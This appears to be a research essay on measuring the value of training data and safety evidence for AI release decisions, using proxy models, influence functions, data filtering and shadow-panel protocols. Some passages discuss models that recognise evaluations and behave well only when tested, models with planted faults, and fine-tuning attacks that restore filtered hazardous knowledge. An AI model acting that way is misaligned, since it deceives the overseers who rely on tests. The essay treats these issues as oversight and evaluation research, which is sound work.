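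The smallest proxies were less reliable. Models with 40 million parameters, which took 370 times less computation than the large model, still tracked it well on four of the six tests but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies to select training data for the large model, the benefit began to shrink once a proxy used only a quarter of the large model's computation. So a proxy that ranks whole training sets correctly can still be too small for choosing individual texts.

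Magnusson and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *DataDecide*, with 25 collections of training text, three seeds and models of up to 1 billion parameters. When one of two collections produced better models at 150 million parameters, it also did so at the largest size about 80% of the time. That is useful for choosing training data, but a safety team relying on such small models would be wrong in about one comparison in five.

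A withholding test is probably harder for a proxy than these comparisons were. The ten sets in the study by Khaddaj and colleagues were very different, whereas two sets that differ by one of 20 equal sources share at least 95% of their data. Variation between seeds could easily hide the effect of such a small difference. The large models in both studies were also far below the frontier, and neither study shows whether a small model responds to red-team transcripts as a model that can plan an attack or recognise a test would.

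Outside auditors may also not know how the developer built the model. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) assumed that an outsider has the training data but not the trained model. A proxy model from the same architecture family gave useful estimates, even when it was a different size. Proxies from other families failed, including those trained to imitate the target model's answers. An auditor who wants to use a proxy should therefore ask the developer for the architecture as well as the data.

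### Starting near the end of training

A developer can also use the full-size model but repeat only part of its training. The developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, shortly before the data enters training, then continues from that point once with the data and once without it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 550 billion tokens, with the last 50 billion in a separate stage of more specialised text. If 20 sources entered only in that last stage, the developer could run the first stage three times, once for each seed, and then branch from those three checkpoints into 63 short runs. This would take 4,650 billion tokens, about as many as eight and a half full runs, instead of the 34,650 billion needed for 63 full runs.

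The result covers only what the data does after the branch. Ilyas and Engstrom describe the same limit in their own shortcut, which treats a partly trained model as the starting point and so can't account for data the model has already seen. A developer could check how much this matters by training one or two pairs of models from the beginning and comparing them with the branched pairs.

Fine-tuning the finished model with and without the source takes even less compute. If the source enters only at that stage, as red-team transcripts may often do, this is an exact withholding test apart from variation between seeds. It is a poor guide to the effect of data that the model would have seen from the start.

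O'Brien and colleagues provide evidence of this. They trained models without hazardous biology text, then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of it to test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted this fine-tuning, even after 10,000 steps. So adding the text late had much less effect than including it throughout training. The comparison isn't exact, because the unfiltered model had seen far more biology text than the attack contained.

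Further training can also undo the effect of data added late in training. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that alters a finished model so that it can't process harmful material properly. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made the method ineffective. A developer that measures the value of safety data straight after adding it may therefore credit the data with a benefit that the next round of training removes.

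### Estimating a removal from one trained model

Training data attribution estimates the effect of removing data without retraining the model. Most of its methods build on the influence function, a tool from classical statistics.

Give every training example a weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the model trains on the example and 0 if it doesn't. Let $f(w)$ be the measurement of interest for a model trained with those weights. The influence of an example is the slope of $f$ when all weights are 1, which is how fast the measurement changes as the example counts for slightly less or more. If that slope stays constant, the effect of removing a set of examples $R$ is

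$$f(\text{without } R) - f(\text{all data}) \approx -\sum_{i \in R} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

The difficulty is finding the slope, because the weights affect the model through the whole of its training. Standard methods estimate it from the finished model in three steps:

1. For each training example, calculate its gradient, the direction in which that example would push the model's parameters.
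2. Calculate the gradient of the test question in the same way, and correct it for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction.
3. Multiply the two together. A large result means that training on the example moved the model in a direction that matters for the question.

Storing a gradient for every example takes a lot of space. For GPT-2 small and about 233,000 training texts, an existing method called LoGRA used 575 gibibytes. Li and colleagues compressed the gradients further, reducing storage to about a ninth of that with similar accuracy.

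They checked the estimates against the 2,550 training runs. For each of 487 test passages, they ranked the 50 removed texts once by estimated influence and once by the measured effect of removing them. The average rank correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.36 for LoGRA. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings match exactly. At these values, the estimates contain some information but would often misjudge an individual text. Some of the mismatch may come from noise that remains in the measured effects even after averaging over 50 seeds.

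Repeatedly retraining models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Li and colleagues used two substitutes. They trained the model for one extra step on the top-ranked examples and checked whether the expected answer became more likely. They also had a language model judge whether the top-ranked example was relevant to the question. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it rated 18% of these examples completely irrelevant. Neither substitute measures what would have happened if the example had been missing, so the evidence is weakest for the largest models, which take the most compute to retrain.

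Adding up influence scores also ignores how examples interact. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) note in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that this can count near-duplicates more than once. The sum can also be too low, as it would be for the two copied tests in the release example.

### Following a training run backwards

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates the slope exactly instead of estimating it from the finished model. It starts with the measurement at the end of training and works back through the run one step at a time. At each step, it reloads the model as it was then and calculates how much each example in that batch contributed to the final measurement, including through its effects on later steps. An example's influence is the sum of these contributions.

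Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random parts of the training data and retraining with the same seed. When they removed 1% of the data from an image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC predicted the size of the changes in loss, not just their ranking.

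Each measurement takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once, so a separate calculation for every test question soon requires a lot of compute. But a measurement can be any single number that changes smoothly with the model, so the average over a whole safety test should count as one measurement. If so, a developer could estimate the effect of removing each of 20 sources, for three seeds, with the compute of 9 to 15 training runs instead of 63.

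The estimates would probably be less accurate than those in the published tests. The method assumes a constant slope, and its predictions got worse as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. They also removed examples at random, which leaves some of every kind of data. A withholding test removes one whole kind, so it changes the training data more than a random removal of the same size, and nothing similar may remain to make up for the loss.

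MAGIC also works only if small changes in the data weights change the model smoothly, and many standard training methods need adjustment to meet this condition. A release decision switches abruptly from yes to no at a threshold. MAGIC could estimate how a test score would change, but the developer would still have to work out whether the new score would have changed the decision.

### Scores that point the wrong way

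In the pricing study by Xu and colleagues, influence scores ranked data sources in nearly the reverse order of their measured utility, with an average correlation of −0.93. A buyer who relied on the scores would generally have paid more for less useful data.

Xu and colleagues measured utility by removing each source and retraining, but the model was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, rather than a language model. Each of the three subjects had 12 training examples, split into four sources of three examples each. They call the experiment a small trial and attribute the negative correlation to the tiny amount of data and to errors in the correction for curvature.

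A simpler explanation is that the scores and the measured utilities have opposite signs. By the paper's formula, a score is positive if giving a source more weight raises the model's loss. A helpful source lowers the loss, so its score should be negative, while its measured utility is positive. If the researchers compared the two without reversing one, accurate scores would produce a correlation close to −1. Random errors would be more likely to scatter the ranking than to reverse it in all three subjects, where the correlations were −0.88, −0.94 and −0.98. Ilyas and Engstrom also point out that influence functions usually work very well for models such as logistic regression. The study is therefore weak evidence against influence functions, though it shows how easily someone could misread their scores.

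One retraining run can catch such a mistake. If removing the best-scoring sources improves the model, the ranking is reversed. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check in *From Behavior to Provenance*, using a small model that makes predictions from tables of data. They trained it on 5,000 artificial tasks and recorded how they had generated each one. They then ranked the tasks by influence, removed some, and retrained from scratch for the same number of steps.

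Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest scores lowered the model's accuracy measure, averaged over 22 real datasets, by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs. Removing the lowest-scoring 5% raised it by 0.003. These effects were in the expected direction, but small.

Bouadi and colleagues also tested whether data that resembles a behaviour is the data that causes it. Some of the artificial tasks contained shortcuts, misleading patterns that let a model get the right answer for the wrong reason. TracIn, another attribution method, was better than the influence function at ranking shortcut tasks near the top as causes of shortcut behaviour. But removing the shortcut tasks that the influence function picked had a larger effect.

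The same could happen to a developer that searches its training data for the cause of deceptive answers. The examples that look most relevant may be stories about deception, while those whose removal would change the model may look ordinary. Having a language model judge relevance, as Li and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Models that never read the hazardous text

Most of these methods try to avoid training models from scratch, but O'Brien and colleagues did so with language models of 6.9 billion parameters, some trained with text about hazardous biology and some without it. They wanted to protect open-weight models. Anyone can download and modify these models, and the developer can't monitor how people use them or take them back.

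They removed text in two stages. A program looked for documents that contained at least two terms from a list, such as the names of pathogens. The text classifier could then read those documents and decide which to keep. The researchers compared three models:

| Model | Removed from the first 500 billion tokens | Removed from the last 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | nothing | nothing |
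| Weak filter | every document with listed terms (8.4%) | only those that the classifier also rejected (5.0%) |
| Strong filter | every document with listed terms (8.4%) | every document with listed terms (9.4%) |

The percentages are shares of documents. The filters erred on the side of removing too much, so they also removed some harmless biology text. The experiment therefore measures the effect of removing everything the filters caught, not just the hazardous text.

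The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Some were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options.

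On that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and their protection survived more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the protection from earlier methods. The study's error bars come from repeated attacks on the same models, so they don't show how much the results would vary if several models were trained on the same data. Effects this large are unlikely to be due to the random seed alone, but a test of a less influential source would need more than one model for each condition.

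The researchers also added false biology text to the training data, expecting it to make the models' knowledge even worse. It often raised the models' scores instead, perhaps because text that merely resembled biology helped them guess. The researchers would not have found this without training models on the data and testing them.

Models trained without the hazardous text still did well on questions when someone gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such a passage. The value of filtering therefore depends on what an attacker can look up, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the information may gain little from the model.

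The study doesn't show whether filtering would change a release decision. Without a test, the developer in the release example would release the model only if the chance of danger were below 5%. A filter that reduced that chance from 10% to 6% wouldn't change the decision, but one that reduced it to 4% would. To estimate the reduction from a score on biology questions, the developer would need to know how much the missing knowledge would hinder a real attacker. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and can block dangerous requests might gain less from filtering than one that publishes the weights.

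These models were also too weak to make releasing them a difficult decision. Training one took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly 1,700 times as many. Although filtering had changed what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues released all of them, including the unfiltered one, so that other researchers could compare them.

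## How could a withholding test be run on a safety decision?

The change log at micro1 never listed an evaluation finding as the reason for a change, so nobody could work out afterwards what the evaluations had contributed. To find out what a source contributes, a developer has to record what people decide without it. No developer appears to have published such a test on a real release decision. The designs in this table are ordered roughly from easiest to run to strongest. They are proposals, although researchers have tried parts of some of them.

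| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ask decision-makers beforehand how each result would move them | which results they expect to matter | what they would do on seeing the result |
| Record a provisional decision before revealing each source | how often the same people change their minds | whether they would have decided more carefully if no more evidence were coming |
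| Give matched panels different files | how the source changes decisions | whether the changed decisions are better |
| Replay past decisions with and without the source | the effect over many decisions, and sometimes the outcome | whether today's decisions would respond in the same way |
| Use simulated cases with a known truth | the effect on losses | whether real cases resemble the simulated ones |

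### Writing down the decision first

All of these designs need a named decision. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) advise evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a safety evaluation before they build it. In their example, a decision-maker is worried about attacks on infrastructure within one state. If the state has no nuclear plants, a test of attacks on nuclear plants is irrelevant to the decision. They also want experts to agree beforehand on the level at which a capability counts as dangerous, because a dispute about this does more damage once the results are known.

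*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for reporting evaluations that includes an item where evaluators state which decisions the results inform and which outcomes would trigger action. The accompanying platform covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but it draws mainly on published sources, so commitments made before a test have to be recorded elsewhere, such as in a public preregistration. For the median benchmark, the available documentation fills only 10.7% of the platform's fields, so outsiders will rarely learn from it what a test was for.

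In *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Netflix argue that each evaluation should have a clear role in decisions. An evaluation might block a launch because of a rare but damaging failure, but it can also have a role without deciding a release, such as helping engineers fix a weakness. The researchers disagreed about how much people should have to write down before a test. Some wanted stated hypotheses, and others expected that requiring them would lead to false precision and poor answers from annoyed colleagues. For a withholding test, one sentence for each possible result may be enough, such as "if the audit finds deception, we restrict the model".

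### Asking how a result would change the decision

The easiest design to run is a survey in which each decision-maker states, before seeing a source's results, what they would do after each possible result. If the answer is always the same, the source is probably worth little to that decision.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did something similar with beliefs. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and 3 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that probability considerably and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own forecast of extinction.

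The ranking depends on the expected change in belief, so a shocking but very unlikely event scores low. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 2%. One event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise that estimate to 20%. Another has a 30% chance and would raise it only to 4%. The average change, including the small fall in the estimate if the event doesn't happen, is 0.36 percentage points for the first event and 1.2 points for the second.

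The highest-scoring question, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual, scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harms, while the experts also valued questions about whether developers had managed to align AI. There were few participants, so this is only weak evidence that the groups differ.

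McCaslin and colleagues call their measure the value of information, but it tracks changes in belief rather than reductions in loss. In the release example, a flag that raised the chance of danger from 0.5% to 3.9% would score well even though the developer would release the model anyway. A developer that copied the method should therefore ask about choices as well as probabilities. It could also ask fewer questions. The study took more than 20 interviews, and McCaslin and colleagues now suggest writing only one or two questions per interview.

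Another difficulty is that an event can both reveal a danger and make people respond to it. Experts in a study published by the Forecasting Research Institute thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems had, for example, stopped many citizens from voting. One reader objected that such a warning might push governments to act and so reduce the risk. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event, and that a similar group in another study did expect escalating warnings, with many deaths or great damage, to lower the risk. A survey about a safety decision should ask separately what a bad result would reveal about the model and what the company would do next.

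People may also misjudge how they will react to evidence they have not yet seen. In an online experiment reported in *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024), a computer picked one of two bags and drew a coloured ball from it. Some participants saw the ball and then estimated which bag it came from. Others gave an estimate for each colour before seeing the ball. The estimates made beforehand were on average a third further from the correct figures, and they moved too little in response to the evidence. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) offers a theory of such errors, in which people draw fewer inferences from hypothetical information than from observed information.

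A survey may therefore make a useful source look worthless. If the developer in the release example starts with a 10% belief that the model is dangerous, a clear test result lowers that to 2.4%, and the developer should release the model. Someone imagining the result might lower it only to 6% and say they would still hold the model. The survey would then record no change of decision, even though the test is worth 2.15 per model. In the experiment, the extra error disappeared when the evidence was equally strong in both directions, but many safety tests are better at clearing safe models than at catching dangerous ones, or the reverse.

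### Checking predictions instead of decisions

Researchers can check a prediction about a model more quickly than they can learn whether releasing it was wise. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that regulators use such predictions to test how well developers understand their models. The developer submits its test results, and the regulator writes more tests of the same general kind. The developer reads a description of the new tests and predicts whether the model will succeed at each, without being able to run the model on them. The regulator then runs the tests. If the predictions are close to chance, the regulator could ask for more evaluation, require stricter monitoring or block the release.

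Asking people to predict a model's behaviour could become a withholding test if one group had a certain source and another did not. The difference in their accuracy would show how much the source helps with prediction. Chan suggests a comparison group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. Using that group would in effect withhold all the detailed evidence at once.

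The regulator has to decide how much to reveal about the new tests, because too much detail could let the developer rehearse them and too little could make accurate prediction impossible even for a well-understood model. If the regulator punishes only underestimates of dangerous ability, developers will learn to overestimate it. Chan also concedes that running more tests might be simpler than asking anyone to predict their results. Even a source that greatly improves predictions may not change a release decision, as the road authorities showed with better ice forecasts.

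### Recording a provisional decision

Medical researchers ask a doctor for a treatment plan before and after the doctor sees a scan. People making AI safety decisions could likewise record what they would do, and how likely they think the model is to be dangerous, before they open each source of evidence. This adds little work because they have to read the evidence anyway.

The order in which readers see the sources affects what the test measures. If the outside audit always comes last, the test estimates the audit's leave-one-out value, because readers already have everything else. If the organiser shuffles the order from case to case, averaging the changes that follow the audit gives something closer to its Shapley value. A developer deciding whether to cancel the audit should put it last.

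Readers may give little thought to a provisional choice, as doctors may with a first plan. In a practice exercise, the organiser could end some cases at random before showing the last source, so that readers never know whether a choice will be final. This wouldn't be safe in an actual release decision.

In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reported an exercise in which the options changed. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional robotics firm that wanted to use Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The team began with a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for its own use of the model. Reviewers understood that case to cover harms above $1 billion, but RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team found serious gaps, limited the plan to a coding agent for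 product developers, and added controls. In the end, the team replaced the deployment decision with a review of further funding.

A form with only "release" and "hold" as options would have had no place to record this result. Provisional records should include space to add a new option and the evidence that prompted it.

The exercise also produced a register of things the decision-maker doesn't understand. For each entry, the decision-maker records how well they grasp it and whether the decision depends on it. A developer could use such a register to choose sources for a withholding test, starting with costly ones that no decision seems to depend on. But the exercise doesn't show what any source was worth, because the team withheld no evidence and nobody took the tests it devised of the decision-maker's understanding, which included predicting what would follow if an item of evidence were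 weaker.

### Giving two panels different files

A stronger design has different people make the same decision with different evidence. An organiser recruits reviewers with similar experience and randomly assigns them to two panels. The control panel gets the full file, and the denied panel gets the same file with one source removed. Neither panel has to imagine a result or forget one it has already seen.

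Both should be shadow panels, whose choices don't affect the model. The actual decision-makers keep all the evidence and decide as usual, so they still see any warning in the withheld source and can stop the release. The developer still learns how people decide without that source. If a shadow panel notices a danger the decision-makers have missed, the organiser should tell them at once.

Software companies already use a similar arrangement. Chou and colleagues describe shadow evaluations, in which a company runs its current model and a possible replacement on the same requests but shows users only the current model's answers.

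A shadow panel is safe because its decisions are not carried out, but this also makes them less informative. Its members may take less care because nothing depends on them, or may be bolder because nobody will blame them. And if the panel denied the data would release a model that the company holds back, nobody sees what the release would have done. When the panels disagree and either choice is acceptable, such as releasing now or after two more weeks of internal use, the developer could choose between them at random, as in medical trials that randomise only discordant cases. It should not do this when one panel has seen evidence of serious danger.

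### Replaying past decisions

A company that makes few release decisions can give the files from old decisions to new panels, with a source removed from some of the files. This produces cases quickly. Later use may have shown whether a released model was safe, but there is no such record for models that the company held back.

The main objection to replays is hindsight. Reviewers who know that a model later broke into another company's systems will notice warnings in its file that seemed minor at the time. The organiser can remove names and dates, choose reviewers who weren't involved, and include only documents that existed on the day of the decision. Mixing well-known failures with uneventful releases also makes it harder for reviewers to guess the outcome from the fact that a case was chosen. At the end, reviewers could say whether they recognised the model, so that the organiser can analyse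 the recognised cases separately.

AI reviewers would make replays much cheaper, but they may have learned a decision's outcome in training. Chou and colleagues give a similar warning about using language models to predict the results of past experiments. A developer could test only decisions made after the reviewing model's training data ends, though very few may qualify.

Even if a replay avoids hindsight, it measures only what a source was worth to an earlier decision. A log that added nothing to a decision made when models could barely use tools may matter a great deal now.

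### Simulated cases with a known truth

Weather researchers simulate an atmosphere so that they know its exact state. Safety researchers could similarly plant faults in some models, as AuditBench did for its AI investigator, and give panels both these models and models with no planted fault. Because the researchers would know which models are dangerous, they could calculate the loss from every choice. This is the only one of the five designs that can routinely measure the effect on outcomes without putting anyone at risk.

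The share of dangerous models among the cases can distort the estimate of what the test is worth. In the release example, a developer who thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous gains 2.15 per model from the test. If half of the simulated models were dangerous, a clear test result would still leave an 18% chance of danger. A panel that knew this would hold back every model, and the test would appear to be worth nothing. The organiser should use a realistic share of dangerous models. If that would require too many cases, the organiser could tell panels to assume the realistic share and weight the results to match it.

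Panels also need to know the gain or loss from each outcome. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) gives AI models a simulated deployment decision with points for success, a penalty for failure after launch and zero for delay. It also tells the model how often reports of this kind reveal problems and how serious those problems tend to be. The model then chooses whether to inspect the safety report. This measures whether the model chooses to read the evidence, but a withholding test would also compare its decisions with and without the report.

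AI panels might help to screen sources before people spend time on them, though the evidence so far is mixed. Chou and colleagues cite a study in which language models imitating particular people predicted those people's answers better than chance but reproduced only some of the patterns from experiments. They advise checking a random sample of whatever a screening model rejects. In a withholding test, human panels would therefore retest a random sample of the sources whose removal did not change the AI panels' decisions.

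### A protocol for a release decision

This protocol is a proposal with invented numbers. It tests an outside audit and uses the losses from the release example: 100 for releasing a dangerous model, 5 for holding any model, 2 for restricting a safe model, and 27 for restricting a dangerous one. With these losses, releasing has the lowest expected loss when the chance that the model is dangerous is below 2.7%, restricting when it is between 2.7% and 12%, and holding when it is above 12%.

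1. The developer writes down the options, the losses, the cost of the audit and the rule for keeping or dropping it.
2. An organiser removes the audit from one copy of the file, along with every summary, chart or email that reveals its findings.
3. The organiser randomly assigns reviewers to two shadow panels and gives them the same amount of time. One panel gets the full file and the other gets the reduced file.
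4. Each reviewer privately records a choice, a probability of danger and any further information they looked for. The panel then discusses the case and records a joint choice.
5. The actual decision-makers, who have the full file, make the real decision without seeing either panel's choice.
6. If the panels disagree, a separate group reviews the case using later evidence, such as new tests or records of the model in use. It doesn't know which panel made which choice, and doesn't treat the full-file panel's choice as correct.

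The developer repeats this for each decision. Suppose that the panels disagree in 5 of 100 decisions:

| Model | Choice with the audit | Choice without it | Chance of danger after review | Expected saving from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hold | release | 20% | 15 |
| B | restrict | release | 4% | 1 |
| C | release | restrict | 1% | 1.25 |
| D | hold | restrict | 4% | −2 |
| E | hold | release | 2% | −3 |

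The audit saves 12.25 in total, or about 0.12 per decision. If it costs 0.1 per decision, it saves slightly more than it costs. But this result depends entirely on model A, without which the audit would have left the developer 2.75 worse off. If the reviewers had put the chance that A was dangerous at 17% instead of 20%, the audit would no longer have covered its cost. The developer should examine A much more closely before acting on the total.

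A sensible rule would require more evidence to drop a source than to keep it. The developer could keep the audit while its estimated saving exceeds its cost. If the saving falls short, the developer would first check that it had compared enough decisions and that the audit also added little in simulated cases with severe faults. It could then commission audits less often before stopping them. After dropping the audit, it should retest the other sources, since one of them may have been redundant only because the audit provided the same information.

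A data source that seems redundant can matter later, as it did in the evaluations at micro1. Zhang and Esposito report that when reviewers' overall rating of the agent's test version fell sharply, the scores on the detailed checklist barely moved. If micro1 had dropped the overall rating because the checklist seemed to cover everything, its reviewers' scores would hardly have shown the problem.

### Why one change can take 59 decisions to see

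An audit that costs 0.1 per decision, and saves 2 on average whenever it changes one, has to change 5% of decisions to pay for itself. The developer might compare many decisions and never see a change, even if the audit does meet that rate. With independent decisions, the chance of seeing no change in $n$ of them is $0.95^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer needs

$$1 - 0.95^n \ge 0.95, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

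The developer therefore needs 59 decisions.

| Share of decisions that the source changes | Decisions needed for a 95% chance of seeing a change |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

At one release decision a month, 59 decisions would take almost five years. If no decision changed in the first year, the developer could rule out only rates of change above about 22%, at 95% confidence. Asking 59 panels about the same model wouldn't speed this up, because their answers would show how much reviewers vary rather than how often the audit changes decisions across models.

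Fifty-nine decisions is also a minimum, because one change doesn't show whether the source improved the decision or how often it will change others. It also doesn't show that the source caused the change, since two panels can disagree even with identical files. The organiser can measure how often that happens by adding a third panel with the full file. If the two full-file panels disagree in 8% of cases, and a full-file panel and the denied panel disagree in 13%, the missing source accounts for roughly 5 percentage points of the disagreement. If the organiser measured the two rates on separate sets of decisions, each set would need nearly 590 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

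Zhang and Esposito made a comparable check on micro1's scores. The adjusted average changed by 0.20 standard deviations around the April update, but by only 0.02 around when a supplier launched a new model that micro1 wasn't using. Such a comparison helps show how much the scores would have changed without the update.

### Few decisions and rare disasters

Major releases are too few and too different for a withholding test to rely on a simple count of results, since the next model may have new abilities, users and safeguards. It is best to start with smaller, more frequent decisions, such as whether to investigate an alert, approve a training run or give a customer access to a restricted function. Several developers could also pool their cases if they agreed on common options and records. The results would apply mainly to those smaller decisions, so a developer couldn't assume that logs which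 rarely matter for customer access are useless for a major release.

Withholding tests are harder to run for rare disasters. Suppose a monitor changes one decision in 1,000 but prevents a loss of 10,000 when it does. It prevents an average loss of 10 per decision, yet the developer would need 2,995 decisions for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, and nobody should wait for that many real cases.

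Developers can instead estimate separately how often dangerous cases occur and how much the monitor helps in them. They can use simulated disasters for the second estimate. Suppose the monitor raises the share of dangerous cases that a panel stops by 60 percentage points. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, the panel stops 6 more dangerous cases per 10,000 decisions. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, it stops 0.6 more. This approach requires fewer real decisions, but the result still depends heavily on the estimated frequency. Chou and colleagues warn that simulations can also miss rare situations, which can be catastrophic in self-driving cars.

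### Searching elsewhere, and models that recognise tests

A panel that lacks one source may search harder in the others and reach the same decision, making the missing source appear to have no value. If the company would also search harder after cancelling the source, this effect belongs in the estimate, but so does the extra work. If a panel needs 40 more hours of testing to replace an audit, the audit saves 40 hours, even though no decision changed.

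The organiser can limit panels to a fixed file, to measure what the withheld source contributes when nobody can replace it, or let them request more tests, to measure what it contributes after people adapt. Comparing the two results shows how much the other sources can make up for the loss.

A source can also make people search less for other information. In a theoretical model, *Does AI Help or Harm?* shows that this can't lower the average quality of decisions if people reason correctly and there are only two possible states, such as dangerous and safe, but that it can when there are three. The paper's example is a patient who may have a mild condition, have a severe one, or be someone the treatment would harm. A panel distinguishing safe models, careless models and models that hide their aims might face the same problem, which is another reason to record what each panel looks up.

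A model may also recognise an evaluation and behave well only because it is being tested. The full-file panel may then release the model while the denied panel holds it, so the evaluation has changed the decision, possibly for the worse. A reviewer who relies on more tests of the same kind would wrongly approve the release. The review of discordant cases should therefore use evidence from ordinary use wherever possible, and the simulated cases should include models trained to pass the test while misbehaving elsewhere. Neither step can reveal a model that behaves well whenever it is observed.

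### Deterrence and other effects outside the file

Engineers who know an audit is coming may fix faults before it begins. Withholding the audit report from one panel doesn't undo those repairs, so both panels judge a model that has already benefited from the audit. A company that found no difference between the panels' decisions might cancel the audit and then see its engineers take less care. Usage logs can similarly deter staff or customers from misusing a model, even if nobody reads most of the entries.

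To measure deterrence, the developer has to vary how likely teams think an audit is. For low-risk internal projects, it could tell some teams that an audit is certain and others that there is a one in four chance of one, then count the faults that each team leaves in its work. It should assign teams to the two groups at random and keep the basic safeguards for all of them. Companies already run experiments on their own testing, and Chou and colleagues report that Netflix does so to measure the cumulative effect of its experimentation programme. Cutting audits of high-risk models could be dangerous even as an experiment, so the developer may have to estimate deterrence from the low-risk projects and allow for a larger effect on high-risk ones.

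Panels also can't show what a source contributed to the model's training. For that, the developer would have to add an estimate from retraining.
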